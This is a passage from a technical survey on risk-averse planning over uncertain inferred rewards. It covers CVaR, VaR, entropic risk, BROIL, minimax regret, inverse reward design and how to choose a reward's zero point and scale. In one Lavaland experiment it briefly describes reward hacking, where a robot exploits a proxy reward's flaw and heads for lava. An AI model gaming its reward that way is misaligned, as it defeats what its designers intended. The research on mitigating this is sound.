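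The maximum is at the VaR because raising σ increases the first term at rate 1 and the subtracted term at rate P(X < σ)/(1 − α), so the total rises until the probability of falling below σ reaches 1 − α. Subtracting the average shortfall within the tail from the VaR then gives the tail's average return. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* develops the theory for discrete scenarios and finite samples, where the formula also turns the search for the best decision into a linear program.

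CVaR has a second description, which matters for whether it can be justified. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015), a survey of the theory, writes it as the lowest mean over a set of probability distributions. The set contains every reweighting of the original distribution in which no outcome's probability is multiplied by more than 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.8 the factor is 5, so the probability of H2 can rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the mean return falls to −5. At α = 0.9 the factor is 10, so H2 can become certain, and the mean falls to −20. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore maximises the mean return under the most pessimistic posterior within these limits.

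### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that they consider desirable, and call a measure with all four "coherent". Written for scores where higher is better, these are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy returns at least as much as another under every hypothesis, its score is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant c to the return under every hypothesis adds c to the score.
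- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Superadditivity: the score of two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores.

VaR has the first three properties but not superadditivity. Suppose the agent has two errands, each with its own detour and shortcut, and each shortcut's patch is dangerous with probability 0.1, independently of the other. At α = 0.9, each shortcut has a VaR of 10. Taking both gives a total return of 20 with probability 0.81, −10 with probability 0.18 and −40 with probability 0.01. The VaR of this total is −10, which is below the 20 obtained by adding the separate VaRs and below the 12 for two detours. An agent using VaR therefore prefers the shortcut on each errand when it considers them separately, but prefers two detours to two shortcuts when it considers them together. CVaR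 is −20 for each shortcut and −13 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −40 because both patches are unlikely to be dangerous at once.

Superadditivity also helps in finding good policies. Together with homogeneity, it makes the score concave, so a blend of two policies scores at least as well as the corresponding average of their scores. If an agent chooses between these two shortcuts by tossing a fair coin, its expected return under each combination of hypotheses is half the total above. The CVaR rises from −20 to −6.5, while the VaR falls from 10 to −5. A concave objective has no local peaks lower than the global one, so a search that keeps climbing can't get stuck on the wrong policy. VaR isn't concave in general, so the same search can get stuck when maximising it.

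Föllmer and Weber doubt that homogeneity is always desirable, since it implies that an acceptable financial position stays acceptable at a million times the size. Homogeneity is more attractive for inferred rewards, because their overall scale is arbitrary and a homogeneous criterion leads to the same policy if every reward is multiplied by ten. Föllmer and Weber also report that CVaR is the least cautious convex measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes and is never more optimistic than VaR. CVaR is therefore hard to avoid for someone who wants a quantile-like criterion but needs concavity.

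### Entropic risk

Entropic risk gives up homogeneity. As a score, it is

−(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)]

where γ > 0 sets the degree of caution. The exponential gives low returns extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of return. As γ approaches zero the score approaches the mean, and as γ grows it approaches the worst case.

At γ = 0.01, the expectation for the shortcut is 0.9e^(−0.1) + 0.1e^(0.2) ≈ 0.936, which gives a score of about 6.56, higher than the detour's. At γ = 0.1, the shortcut's score falls to about −0.68, well below the detour's. The value of γ is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward. If γ stays at 0.01 but every reward is multiplied by ten, the shortcut scores −6.8 and the detour 60, so the choice switches to the detour.

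Entropic risk has an advantage on the two errands because the score of a sum of independent returns is exactly the sum of their scores. An agent that judges the shortcuts separately will therefore reach the same verdict on the pair. Entropic risk is also the only translation-invariant criterion that amounts to maximising the expected utility of the return, a result that Föllmer and Weber trace to Bruno de Finetti's work of 1931. Brown and colleagues say that their method extends to entropic risk if the linear program is replaced with a more general convex problem.

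### The soft-robust objective

CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. Brown and colleagues warn that an agent concerned only with improbable disasters may behave absurdly, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. BROIL and PG-BROIL therefore maximise a blend:

λ E[X] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[X]

The blend is coherent for every λ from 0 to 1, because the mean is CVaR at α = 0 and any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels is coherent.

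At α = 0.9, the shortcut scores 7λ − 20(1 − λ) = 27λ − 20, which exceeds the detour's 6 only if λ is above 26/27, or about 0.963. An agent that puts 95% of the weight on the mean therefore still takes the detour. Under the reweighting described above, the CVaR term gives H2 probability 1, so the blend gives it probability 0.1λ + (1 − λ). At λ = 26/27 this is 4/30, the probability at which a risk-neutral agent would switch to the detour. Weighting the two terms equally (λ = 0.5) raises the effective probability of H2 from 10% to 55%.

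For the same returns and probabilities, the table shows the settings at which an agent that must pick one route takes the shortcut. The detour scores 6 in every case.

| Criterion | Score of the shortcut | When the agent takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | always |
| Worst case | −20 | never |
| VaR | 10 at α = 0.9 | α of 0.9 or less |
| CVaR | −5 at α = 0.8 | α below 0.25 |
| Entropic risk | 6.56 at γ = 0.01 | γ below about 0.021 |
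| Soft-robust, α = 0.9 | −6.5 at λ = 0.5 | λ above 26/27 |

Föllmer and Weber state that one policy has at least as high a CVaR as another at every level α if and only if every expected-utility maximiser who likes more return and dislikes risk ranks the first policy at least as high. The detour has the higher CVaR for α above 0.25 and the shortcut for α below it, so agents that are all averse to risk can disagree about which route to take.

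### Maximising a percentile

Maximising VaR over policies is called percentile optimisation. Delage and Mannor (2010) studied it for uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, and found some forms efficiently solvable and others "highly intractable". The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that the problem is NP-hard for general distributions over rewards, even when the agent knows the transition probabilities. No known algorithm therefore solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

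VaR is hard to maximise because the agent has to choose which hypotheses to ignore. At α = 0.95 with 2,000 equally likely hypotheses, the agent maximises the return y that it reaches under at least 1,900 of them, however low its returns are under the other 100. Finding the best policy is easy once those 100 are chosen, but there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose them, and knowing the best policy for one choice helps little in finding it for another. CVaR doesn't require this choice, because every hypothesis in the tail counts towards the average. For models estimated from a fixed batch of data, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates the percentile problem by planning for the worst case within a set of models.

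Normally distributed rewards are the main exception. Suppose R is normal with mean vector m and covariance matrix Σ. The return u·R is a weighted sum of jointly normal variables, so it is also normal, with mean u·m and standard deviation s = √(uᵀΣu). We can write it as u·m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The 5% quantile of Z is −1.645, so at α = 0.95

VaR = u·m − 1.645 s

For CVaR we need the average of Z over its lowest 5%. The density φ(z) of the standard normal has the derivative −zφ(z), so the integral of zφ(z) from −∞ to −1.645 is −φ(1.645), or about −0.103. Dividing by the probability of the tail, 0.05, gives −2.06, and therefore

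CVaR ≈ u·m − 2.06 s

The standard deviation s is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)u, so it is convex in u. Subtracting a positive multiple of s from the mean u·m gives a concave objective, which commercial solvers can maximise as a second-order cone program. This holds for VaR when α is at least 0.5. With normal rewards, the choice between VaR and CVaR hardly matters, since CVaR at 95% is the same as VaR at about 98%. Entropic risk becomes u·m − γs²/2, which penalises the variance instead of the standard deviation.

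The formulas can be badly wrong when the normality assumption fails. The shortcut has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9, so for α = 0.95 a normal approximation gives a VaR of −7.8 and a CVaR of −11.6, but the true value of both is −20. Posteriors over rewards can easily be this lopsided, with a patch being harmless under most hypotheses and disastrous under a few.

### Estimating the tail from samples

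The argument for CVaR over VaR weakens when the tail is hard to measure. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, CVaR is the average of the 100 lowest. If one of those is lower by 1,000, the CVaR falls by 10 and the VaR doesn't change. Föllmer and Weber note that measures like CVaR are meant to be sensitive to the tail, and that VaR is robust in the classical statistical sense but CVaR is not.

Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, tested how much this matters. They gave a decision-maker two actions whose rewards followed a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution. The second action's reward was higher by a fixed amount, between 5% and 25% of the size of the first action's VaR or CVaR at the 10% level. The decision-maker saw 1,000 samples of each action and chose the one with the better estimated VaR or CVaR. Over 10,000 trials, it picked the right action more often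 with VaR than with CVaR, and the gap grew as the tails got heavier. The test if anything favoured CVaR, because CVaR is further from zero than VaR, which made the difference between the two actions larger when CVaR was used. However, the rewards in this test were unbounded, whereas returns are bounded when the feature weights have a fixed length, as in BROIL, so a single sample can distort the estimate much less.

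### Does caution count twice?

There is a serious argument that an agent should use none of these criteria and simply maximise the mean. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, formulated axioms of rationality and showed that a person whose preferences obey them behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The shape of that function represents the person's aversion to risk. Someone who would turn down a fair bet for £1,000 does so because losing £1,000 would reduce their utility by more than winning £1,000 would increase it.

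Suppose that 10, 6 and −20 are utilities in this sense. Then the person would prefer a gamble between 10 and −20 to a sure 6 whenever the probability of −20 was below 4/30. The −20 already includes any dread they have of crossing the patch. An agent that refuses the shortcut when the probability is 10% counts their caution twice and turns down, on their behalf, a gamble that they would accept.

This is correct for rewards that are utilities in this sense, but inferred rewards rarely are. Under the softmax and Bradley–Terry models, the inferred size of a reward difference depends on how consistently a person chooses one option over another. If the person could foresee the outcome of every option, the data don't show how they would treat a gamble between a good outcome and a terrible one. In the running example, the −20 came from the prior alone, and the returns under H1 and H2 share a scale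 only by convention.

Still, poorly calibrated rewards alone don't justify using CVaR. If the rewards understate how bad a disaster would be, the remedy within expected-utility theory is to apply a concave function to the returns and then take the mean. Entropic risk does this, though the value of γ still needs to be justified.

A better reply is that the posterior itself is uncertain. Its shape depends heavily on β and the prior. If the probability of H2 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.3, the shortcut's mean return could be anything from 8.5 to 1. The article *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* addresses this kind of imprecision with a sequence of nested sets for the unknown parameters, each with its own level of confidence. Ruan and colleagues consider every distribution over rewards within a given distance θ of a reference distribution, and plan for the worst one. They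 measure distance by how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Under this criterion, even an agent that cares only about the mean has to change its behaviour, because its objective becomes

E[u·R] − θ‖u‖

where the expectation uses the reference distribution and the form of ‖u‖, a measure of the size of the occupancy vector, depends on how one measures distance between rewards. With ordinary Euclidean distance, ‖u‖ is the vector's length. The entries of u always sum to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor, so the length is greatest when the agent spends all its time on one action in one state. The penalty pushes the agent to spread its visits and rely less on any single reward being right.

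Ruan and colleagues also prove that maximising the worst-case VaR over distributions around a normal or similarly shaped reference is equivalent to maximising the ordinary VaR at a stricter level. Doubt about the distribution therefore has the same effect as more aversion to risk. In their experiments, an objective that blends the worst-case mean with the worst-case VaR did better than BROIL on both mean return and VaR. But their method optimises VaR and BROIL does not, so the comparison gives little evidence about which one handles the deeper tail better.

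A committed Bayesian would answer that uncertainty about a probability is just more uncertainty to average over. If the possible values for H2 average 0.1, the agent should use 0.1 and take the shortcut. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the axioms, as some economists do. Föllmer and Weber give an example with two bets on an event whose probability nobody knows. One pays if the event happens and the other pays if it doesn't, and a person may have no reason to prefer either. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees a 50% chance of winning, whatever the unknown probability is. A person who is averse to ambiguity values that guarantee, but an expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between the bets sees no gain in the coin toss.

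Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that relaxing the axioms to allow for this preference leads to the rule of maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. CVaR follows this rule, with the reweighted posteriors described earlier as the set. An agent can therefore accept that every reward hypothesis gives the person's true utilities and still maximise CVaR without counting the person's attitude to risk twice, because the utilities capture the attitude to known odds and CVaR adds distrust of the odds themselves.

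That defence has a drawback. At α = 0.8, the shortcut's CVaR is −5, so an agent that maximises CVaR is indifferent between the shortcut and a safe route that returns −5 for certain. A third route might be equivalent to either one, with equal probability, depending on some unrelated fact about the reward. An expected-utility maximiser who was indifferent between the first two routes would also be indifferent to the third, but the third route's CVaR is −8.75. This is because the pessimistic reweighting also shifts the odds of the unrelated fact, even if there is no reason to doubt them. CVaR applies the same pessimism to every part of the posterior, so it doesn't suit someone who doubts only the prior on the patch.

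If distrust of the posterior is the reason for using CVaR, then α should reflect how wrong the posterior might be. Setting α = 0.95 allows for any hypothesis being up to 20 times as likely as it is under the posterior. In the running example, the agent switches to the detour once α exceeds 0.25, which allows for probabilities that are too low by a factor of only 4/3. Anyone who thinks the probability of H2 could easily have been 14% instead of 10% therefore has enough reason to take the detour. No α below 1 helps with a reward function that has zero posterior probability, because any finite multiple of zero is still zero.

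## Planning for the worst reward, and why a zero point is needed

An agent that completely distrusts its posterior can ignore the probabilities and plan for the worst reward function in a set, as the earliest methods did. The planner in inverse reward design does much the same with a list of posterior samples. These methods compare returns across reward functions, treating −20 under one as worse than 6 under another. A person's behaviour provides little basis for such comparisons, so the choice of policy can depend on an arbitrary decision about where to put each reward function's zero.

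### Worst-case planning as a linear program

Syed and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted average of k known reward functions. Their driving simulator has three, which reward speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A weighted average is never lower than its lowest term, so the worst case for any policy puts all the weight on a single reward function, and the planner has to check only k possibilities. It looks for an occupancy vector u and the largest number B such that

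u·Rᵢ − Vᵢ ≥ B for every i from 1 to k

where Rᵢ is the i-th known reward function and Vᵢ is the expert's return under it. B is then the smallest margin by which the policy beats the expert. All the constraints are linear in u and B, including those that make u a valid occupancy vector, so a standard solver can find the policy in a single run.

The largest test was a gridworld of 256 by 256 cells, or 65,536 states, with 64 reward functions. The solver took just under ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, compared with 24 minutes for the fastest version of the iterative method that Syed and Schapire had proposed a year earlier. The gap was wider when there were many reward functions. With 2,304 of them on a grid of 48 by 48, the linear program took 11 seconds and the iterative method 19 minutes. (These times leave out the work of estimating the expert's returns, which the experiments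 supplied exactly.)

The driving test exposed a weakness with one expert, who drove as fast as possible but often hit other cars and left the road. Averaged over 10,000 random weightings of the three rewards, the return was 8.25 for this expert, 8.84 for the linear program's policy and 9.83 for the iterative method's. No policy can beat this expert on speed, so B cannot rise above zero. Any policy that matches the expert's speed and is no worse in other respects reaches B = 0, however many collisions it prevents, and the solver may return any of these policies. Syed and colleagues describe this as a failure to break ties. It can affect any pure worst-case planner, because improvements outside the worst case don't change the planner's objective. A small weight on the mean return, as in BROIL's soft-robust objective, would break the ties.

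### Minimax regret takes more work

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, the permitted reward functions form a region, defined for example by a lower and an upper bound on each reward. The maximum regret of a policy with occupancy vector u is the largest value of

g·r − u·r

over every permitted reward r and every rival policy's occupancy vector g. An adversary who wants to minimise the policy's return has to choose only r, and that problem is linear. An adversary who wants to maximise regret chooses both r and g. The term g·r multiplies one unknown by another, so linear programming no longer suffices.

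The algorithm gets around this by building up a list of the adversary's moves, each consisting of a reward and a rival policy. A linear program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the moves on the list. A second program then searches for the move that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is greater than for any move on the list, the algorithm adds the new move and repeats. Otherwise it stops. The second program needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, so the exact method is feasible only for small problems. Most of the tests used ten states and five actions. Allowing fractional values for those variables made the search much faster, with an average error well under 10%. This version solved a problem about allocating computing resources, with 90 states and ten actions, in under three seconds per solution.

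Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, cite a proof that the general problem is NP-hard. Their method uses the fact that the adversary's rival policy must be optimal for at least one permitted reward. If the computer lists all such policies in advance, a series of small linear programs can replace the difficult search. The length of the list depends much more on the complexity of the reward than on the number of states. When the reward depended on two attributes of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11. With 64 states, increasing the number of attributes from one to four raised the average from 2 to about 6,100, and finding those policies took more than 22 hours.

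A partial list of policies is often good enough. In problems with 256 states and three reward attributes, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took less than two hours, and calculating the minimax regret from them took less than half a second. But Regan and Boutilier later wrote in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that the full list is generally so long that it undermines the speed-up. They proposed adding and removing policies while the user answers questions about the reward.

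The difficulty comes from planning against a whole region of reward functions. Bounds on 50 separate rewards define a box with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) corners, any of which could be the worst case, but a list of 2,000 posterior samples has only 2,000 candidates. The agent can solve the MDP once for each sample, record the best return, and then use one linear program to find the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall from those returns. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the Markov chain has already solved those MDPs to calculate the likelihoods.

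Minimax regret was also useful for deciding which questions to ask about the reward. In the ten-state problems, which had 50 unknown rewards, it took fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average to find a policy with provably zero regret, even though the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width. In the computing problem, the questions concerned only about 12% of the 900 rewards, because an agent doesn't need to know the reward in places that no sensible policy would visit.

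### The worst sample, per trajectory or per step

Inverse reward design provides the planner with sampled weight vectors w₁, w₂, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered two ways to plan for the worst of them. The per-trajectory version chooses the trajectory ξ that maximises

minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) is the vector of feature totals along the trajectory. The per-step version takes the minimum separately in each state s_t and then adds up the results:

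Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s_t)

Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of mud. One sample gives lava −10 and mud 0, and another gives lava 0 and mud −10. The per-trajectory score is −10, because the route totals −10 under either sample. The per-step score adds up the lowest reward that any sample gives each state, so it is −20. The per-step version is more pessimistic but easier to compute, because the agent can assign each state its lowest reward and solve an ordinary MDP. The per-trajectory minimum doesn't split into a reward for each state, so it requires a linear program like the one used by Syed and colleagues.

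Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two versions before their main experiment and found the per-step minimum "substantially more robust". They suspect this is a side effect of representing the posterior by a limited number of samples. With the per-step minimum, the low reward for each terrain, including lava, can come from a different sample, whereas the per-trajectory minimum needs a single sample that assigns low rewards to all of them.

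To see how large this effect could be, suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains and each sample has a one in ten chance of heavily penalising each terrain, independently of the others. With 50 samples, the probability that every terrain is penalised by at least one sample is 98%, but the probability that at least one sample penalises all three is only 5%. Even if lava is the only unfamiliar terrain, a sample that penalises it may also overvalue the target, so the total reward for a route through the lava can still look acceptable.

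The per-step version might also have done better because it is more cautious. Its score for a trajectory is never higher than the per-trajectory score, and the comparison was meant to find a planner that avoids trouble.

Both versions are sensitive to the number of samples. In the detour and shortcut example, H2 has a probability of 0.1, so five samples include it with a probability of 41% and 50 samples with a probability of 99.5%. An agent that does not draw H2 takes the shortcut, so the number of samples affects how cautious the agent is. If the prior puts no limit on how bad lava can be, the worst sample keeps getting worse as the number of samples grows.

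### Lavaland

The main experiment used Lavaland, a gridworld whose cells are dirt, grass, lava or a target. The robot is supposed to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer writes a proxy reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

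In two of the four conditions, the robot can sense the terrain directly. One tests for side effects. The robot has a lava indicator that never comes on in training, so the indicator's weight still comes from the prior. The other tests for reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well on the proxy by exploiting a flaw in it. The robot has two sensors that always agree in training, but on the test map one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target. The posterior does not determine which sensor the reward should depend on, so planning for the worst sample leads the robot to the target that both sensors recognise.

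The remaining two conditions are closer to a real perception problem. Each cell now produces 50 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain, and there is no indicator for lava or any other terrain. The designer wants a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava might exist. In one condition, the designer fits a linear regression from the 50 numbers to these rewards, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other, the designer trains a classifier to recognise those terrains and assigns the rewards to its outputs.

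The robot that planned for the worst sample entered lava less often than the literal one in both of the simpler conditions, even though it had no concept of lava. The linear regression gave essentially the same pattern. Training does little to constrain the weights in directions that don't separate dirt, grass and target. The numbers produced by lava lie partly in those directions, so some samples give lava a low reward.

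The classifier made the problem much harder for every method. It labels each cell as one of the familiar terrains before the proxy assigns a reward, so there is a good chance that it mistakes at least one lava cell for a target. Inference is also harder, because the proxy is no longer a linear function of the 50 numbers. The method has to find a linear reward that explains the behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward is.

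The lava counts measure only how well a robot avoids lava, so a robot that never moved would have a perfect score. They don't show how much time the cautious robot lost or how often it failed to reach the target.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) uses a similar cautious planner as protection while the agent is still learning the reward. The agent encounters environments in batches, asks a human a fixed number of questions about each one, and carries the updated posterior over to the next batch.

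### Where is zero?

When a person chooses the detour over the shortcut, we learn about the difference in value between the two routes, but not the value of either one. The softmax and Bradley–Terry likelihoods also depend only on differences in value, and adding a constant to the features does not change the inverse reward design posterior.

Under H2, the detour returns 6 and the shortcut −20. Adding 30 to both raises these returns to 36 and 10. (With a discount factor of 0.9, this is the same as adding 3 to the reward at every step forever.) The detour is still better by 26, so the person's choices between the routes could not distinguish the new version of H2 from the old one. But the shortcut now returns 10 under both hypotheses, while the detour's worst return is 6, so a worst-case planner switches from the detour to the shortcut.

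CVaR has the same problem. At α = 0.9, adding 30 under H2 raises the shortcut's score from −20 to 10 and leaves the detour's at 6, which reverses their ranking. The same change raises both means by 3, so the shortcut's mean stays ahead by 1. An agent that switches from maximising the mean to any of the cautious criteria therefore needs a common zero point for the reward hypotheses, which it could previously ignore.

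When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the choice of features determines the zero point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an option whose features are all zero returns 0 under every sample, so the worst-case planner rejects it only if an alternative has a positive return under every sample. If we put the zero at the detour, the shortcut returns 4 under H1 and −26 under H2, so the agent takes the detour. If we put it at the shortcut, the detour returns −4 under H1 and 26 under H2, so the agent takes the shortcut.

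The driving simulator of Syed and colleagues provides a less contrived example. Its speed reward is ½, ¾ or 1 per step. The collision reward is 0 on contact with another car and ½ otherwise, and the off-road reward works in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.9, even the slowest car gets a speed return of 5, which is the maximum for either of the other rewards. Syed and Schapire suggest that if no expert is available, the planner can set the expert's returns to zero and maximise its own worst return. With these rewards, such a planner would ignore speed, because speed is never strictly the worst of the three. Subtracting ½ from the speed reward would make the planner take speed into account, even though it would change no preference under any fixed weights.

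### Choosing something to compare with

The usual remedy is to subtract the return of some reference behaviour under each hypothesis, which cancels any additive constant in that hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three choices of reference.

The simplest zero point is the initial state. If its features are set to zero, a robot that stays there gets a reward of 0 under every sampled reward function, so it tends to stay when the samples disagree strongly about everything else. This assumes that staying put is acceptable whichever reward function is true, which is reasonable for a robot parked in a corridor but dangerous for one that starts in the middle of a road.

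The second reference is the average feature values that the robot would have seen in training while optimising the proxy. With this reference, the robot tries to reproduce its training experience whenever the samples disagree. In Lavaland, the training map has no lava, so subtracting these averages doesn't change the lava feature. A route with the usual mix of dirt and grass scores close to zero under every sample, while a route through lava scores low under at least some.

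This reference did best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it did well because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it had seen in training. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. If the robot moved to a place with no dirt or grass, it could not match the training averages.

The third reference summarises all the available trajectories in a single number for each sample:

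cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ

This is the log of the normalising constant in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Subtracting it from a trajectory's reward gives the log of the probability that the maximum-entropy model assigns to that trajectory. The best trajectories dominate the integral, so the result resembles regret. If the two routes are the only trajectories, c is 10.02 under H1 and 6.00 under H2, almost exactly the best return in each case. When there are many trajectories, their number also matters, because a thousand mediocre ones can add more to the integral than one excellent one.

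The baseline regret in BROIL uses a fourth reference, the demonstrator's return. Brown and colleagues estimate the demonstrator's feature totals from the recorded trajectories, so they don't need to know the demonstrator's full policy. The reference doesn't change which policy has the highest mean, but it determines which hypotheses fall in the tail.

In their gridworld, subtracting the demonstrator's return changes the policy, even with the same posterior and the same α. The grid has white and red cells, both with unknown costs, and the demonstrator reaches the exit using only white cells. When the planner maximises the CVaR of the plain return, it takes a short cut through a red cell. Some hypotheses give white cells a high cost and red cells only a slightly higher one, and under these a quick exit limits the total cost. After the demonstrator's return is subtracted, much of the cost of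 the white cells cancels, because the demonstrator incurred it too. The worst hypotheses are now the ones in which red cells have a very high cost, so the planner avoids them altogether.

Baseline regret uses the demonstrator's performance as the standard for every hypothesis. This is sensible if the demonstrator was competent and the aim is to do no worse. But there is no particular reason to use this standard if the demonstrator performed poorly, and there may be no demonstrator if the evidence is a written proxy.

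### Scale

Minimax regret uses the best policy for each hypothesis as its reference, so a shift of 30 under H2 makes no difference to it. It does depend on scale. If we multiply both returns under H2 by 0.1, the detour returns 0.6 and the shortcut −2. The person would still prefer the detour under H2, but the shortcut's regret there falls from 26 to 2.6. The detour's regret under H1 is still 4, so an agent that must pick one route now takes the shortcut. (If it can toss a weighted coin, the best probability of taking the shortcut rises from 13% to 61%.)

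The table collects the choices that a worst-case planner makes between the two routes. Each score is the return minus that of the reference.

| Reference | Detour under H1 and H2 | Shortcut under H1 and H2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 6 | 10 and −20 | detour |
| None, with 30 added under H2 | 6 and 36 | 10 and 10 | shortcut |
| The detour | 0 and 0 | 4 and −26 | detour |
| The shortcut | −4 and 26 | 0 and 0 | shortcut |
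| Best route for each hypothesis | −4 and 0 | 0 and −26 | detour |
| Best route, with H2 multiplied by 0.1 | −4 and 0 | 0 and −2.6 | shortcut |

Scale also affects the mean. Doubling the returns under H2 gives the detour a mean of 6.6 and the shortcut a mean of 5, so a risk-neutral agent switches to the detour.

The evidence constrains the scale of the rewards only if we make an assumption about the person, here that β is the same under every hypothesis. A very small scale then fits badly if the person always chooses the better action, because the softmax model would predict frequent mistakes. Large scales are harder to tell apart. In the earlier softmax example with β = 10, the better action had a probability of 0.88. Doubling the rewards raises this to 0.98, and multiplying them by ten or by a hundred raises it to almost 1. The relative probability of the last two scales therefore depends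 almost entirely on the prior, although the stakes differ by a factor of ten.

Brown and colleagues justify their unit-length weight vectors by noting that scaling a reward function doesn't change its optimal policy. This is true within one hypothesis, but rescaling changes how the hypotheses compare with each other. Suppose hypothesis A gives 1 for reaching a target and ignores lava, while hypothesis B gives 1 for the target and −10 for crossing lava. A already has length one, so it stays the same, but rescaling B makes the target worth about 0.1 and lava about −1.

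Now suppose A and B are equally likely, and the only way to the target is through the lava. Before rescaling, crossing returns 1 under A and −9 under B, for a mean of −4, so even a risk-neutral agent stays where it is. After rescaling, crossing returns 1 under A and about −0.9 under B, so the mean is slightly positive and the agent crosses. The unit-length constraint rules out hypotheses under which lava is a disaster that outweighs everything at stake under the others, and a cautious planner is meant to guard against those hypotheses. The constraint also depends on the units of the features. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the feature by 100, so the same set of weight vectors now includes hypotheses under which a given distance affects the reward 100 times as much.

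Another option is to rescale each hypothesis so that its best and worst routes differ by 1. In the running example, this makes the detour's regret under H1 equal to the shortcut's regret under H2. A risk-neutral agent would then take the shortcut until the probability of H2 reached 50%, instead of 13%. Rescaling treats every hypothesis as equally important, so it discards any real information about the stakes.

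A person could supply the missing information by answering a different kind of question. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* asks whether a particular reward is at least some number b. Decision analysts can rephrase this as a standard gamble, in which the person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery between a very good outcome and a very bad one. If the good outcome counts as 1 and the bad one as 0 under every hypothesis, the value of the certain outcome is the probability of the good outcome at which the person is indifferent. Two fixed outcomes are enough to set both the zero point and the scale, but their values must not be in doubt. If the hypotheses disagree about how much better the good outcome is than the bad one, setting the difference to 1 under all of them is another way of assuming that the stakes are equal.

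## Solving small problems by linear programming

BROIL solves a single linear program to maximise the soft-robust objective, which is λ times the mean return plus 1 − λ times the CVaR. In a linear program, the objective and both sides of every constraint are weighted sums of the unknowns. Solvers for such problems are fast and find a global optimum rather than a merely local one.

### From ordinary planning to BROIL

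Suppose first that the agent knows the reward vector r. Its return is u·r, where u is the occupancy vector, so planning means finding the valid occupancy vector with the highest u·r. A vector is valid if its entries are non-negative and it satisfies, for every state s,

Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′)

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left-hand side is the total of discounted visits to s. The right-hand side says where those visits come from: the agent either starts in s or arrives there from some state s′ one step later, which is why γ appears. These equations are the flow constraints. In the earlier example, the agent spends one step in state A and then stays in state B for ever. B's total of 9 satisfies its constraint because 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9) = 9.

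Now replace r with N reward hypotheses R₁, …, R_N, which have probabilities p₁, …, p_N. With posterior samples, each probability is usually 1/N. The policy's return under hypothesis i is Rᵢ·u, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR turns the soft-robust objective into

λ Σᵢ pᵢ (Rᵢ·u) + (1 − λ) [σ − Σᵢ pᵢ (σ − Rᵢ·u)₊ / (1 − α)]

The formula defines CVaR as a maximum over the threshold σ. Since we are already maximising over u, we can treat σ as one more unknown and maximise over both together.

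The only part that isn't linear is the shortfall (σ − Rᵢ·u)₊, which is zero when the return is above the threshold. The standard trick is to introduce an unknown zᵢ for each hypothesis and require it to be at least zero and at least σ − Rᵢ·u. These constraints would allow zᵢ to exceed the shortfall, but a larger zᵢ lowers the objective, so at the optimum the two are equal. For the shortcut at α = 0.8, with σ = 10, z is 0 for H1 and 30 for H2, as in the earlier calculation. The full program is:

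maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢ (Rᵢ·u) + (1 − λ) [σ − Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α)]

subject to

- the flow constraint for every state s
- zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢ·u for every hypothesis i
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action, and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every hypothesis.

In their appendix, Brown and colleagues write this as a minimisation of the negative objective, but with the wrong sign on the z term. When λ is below 1, raising any zᵢ then improves the objective, and no constraint limits how large zᵢ can be, so the program has no finite solution. The main text has the correct sign, and the experiments must have used it too, but anyone who implements BROIL from the appendix will need to correct the sign.

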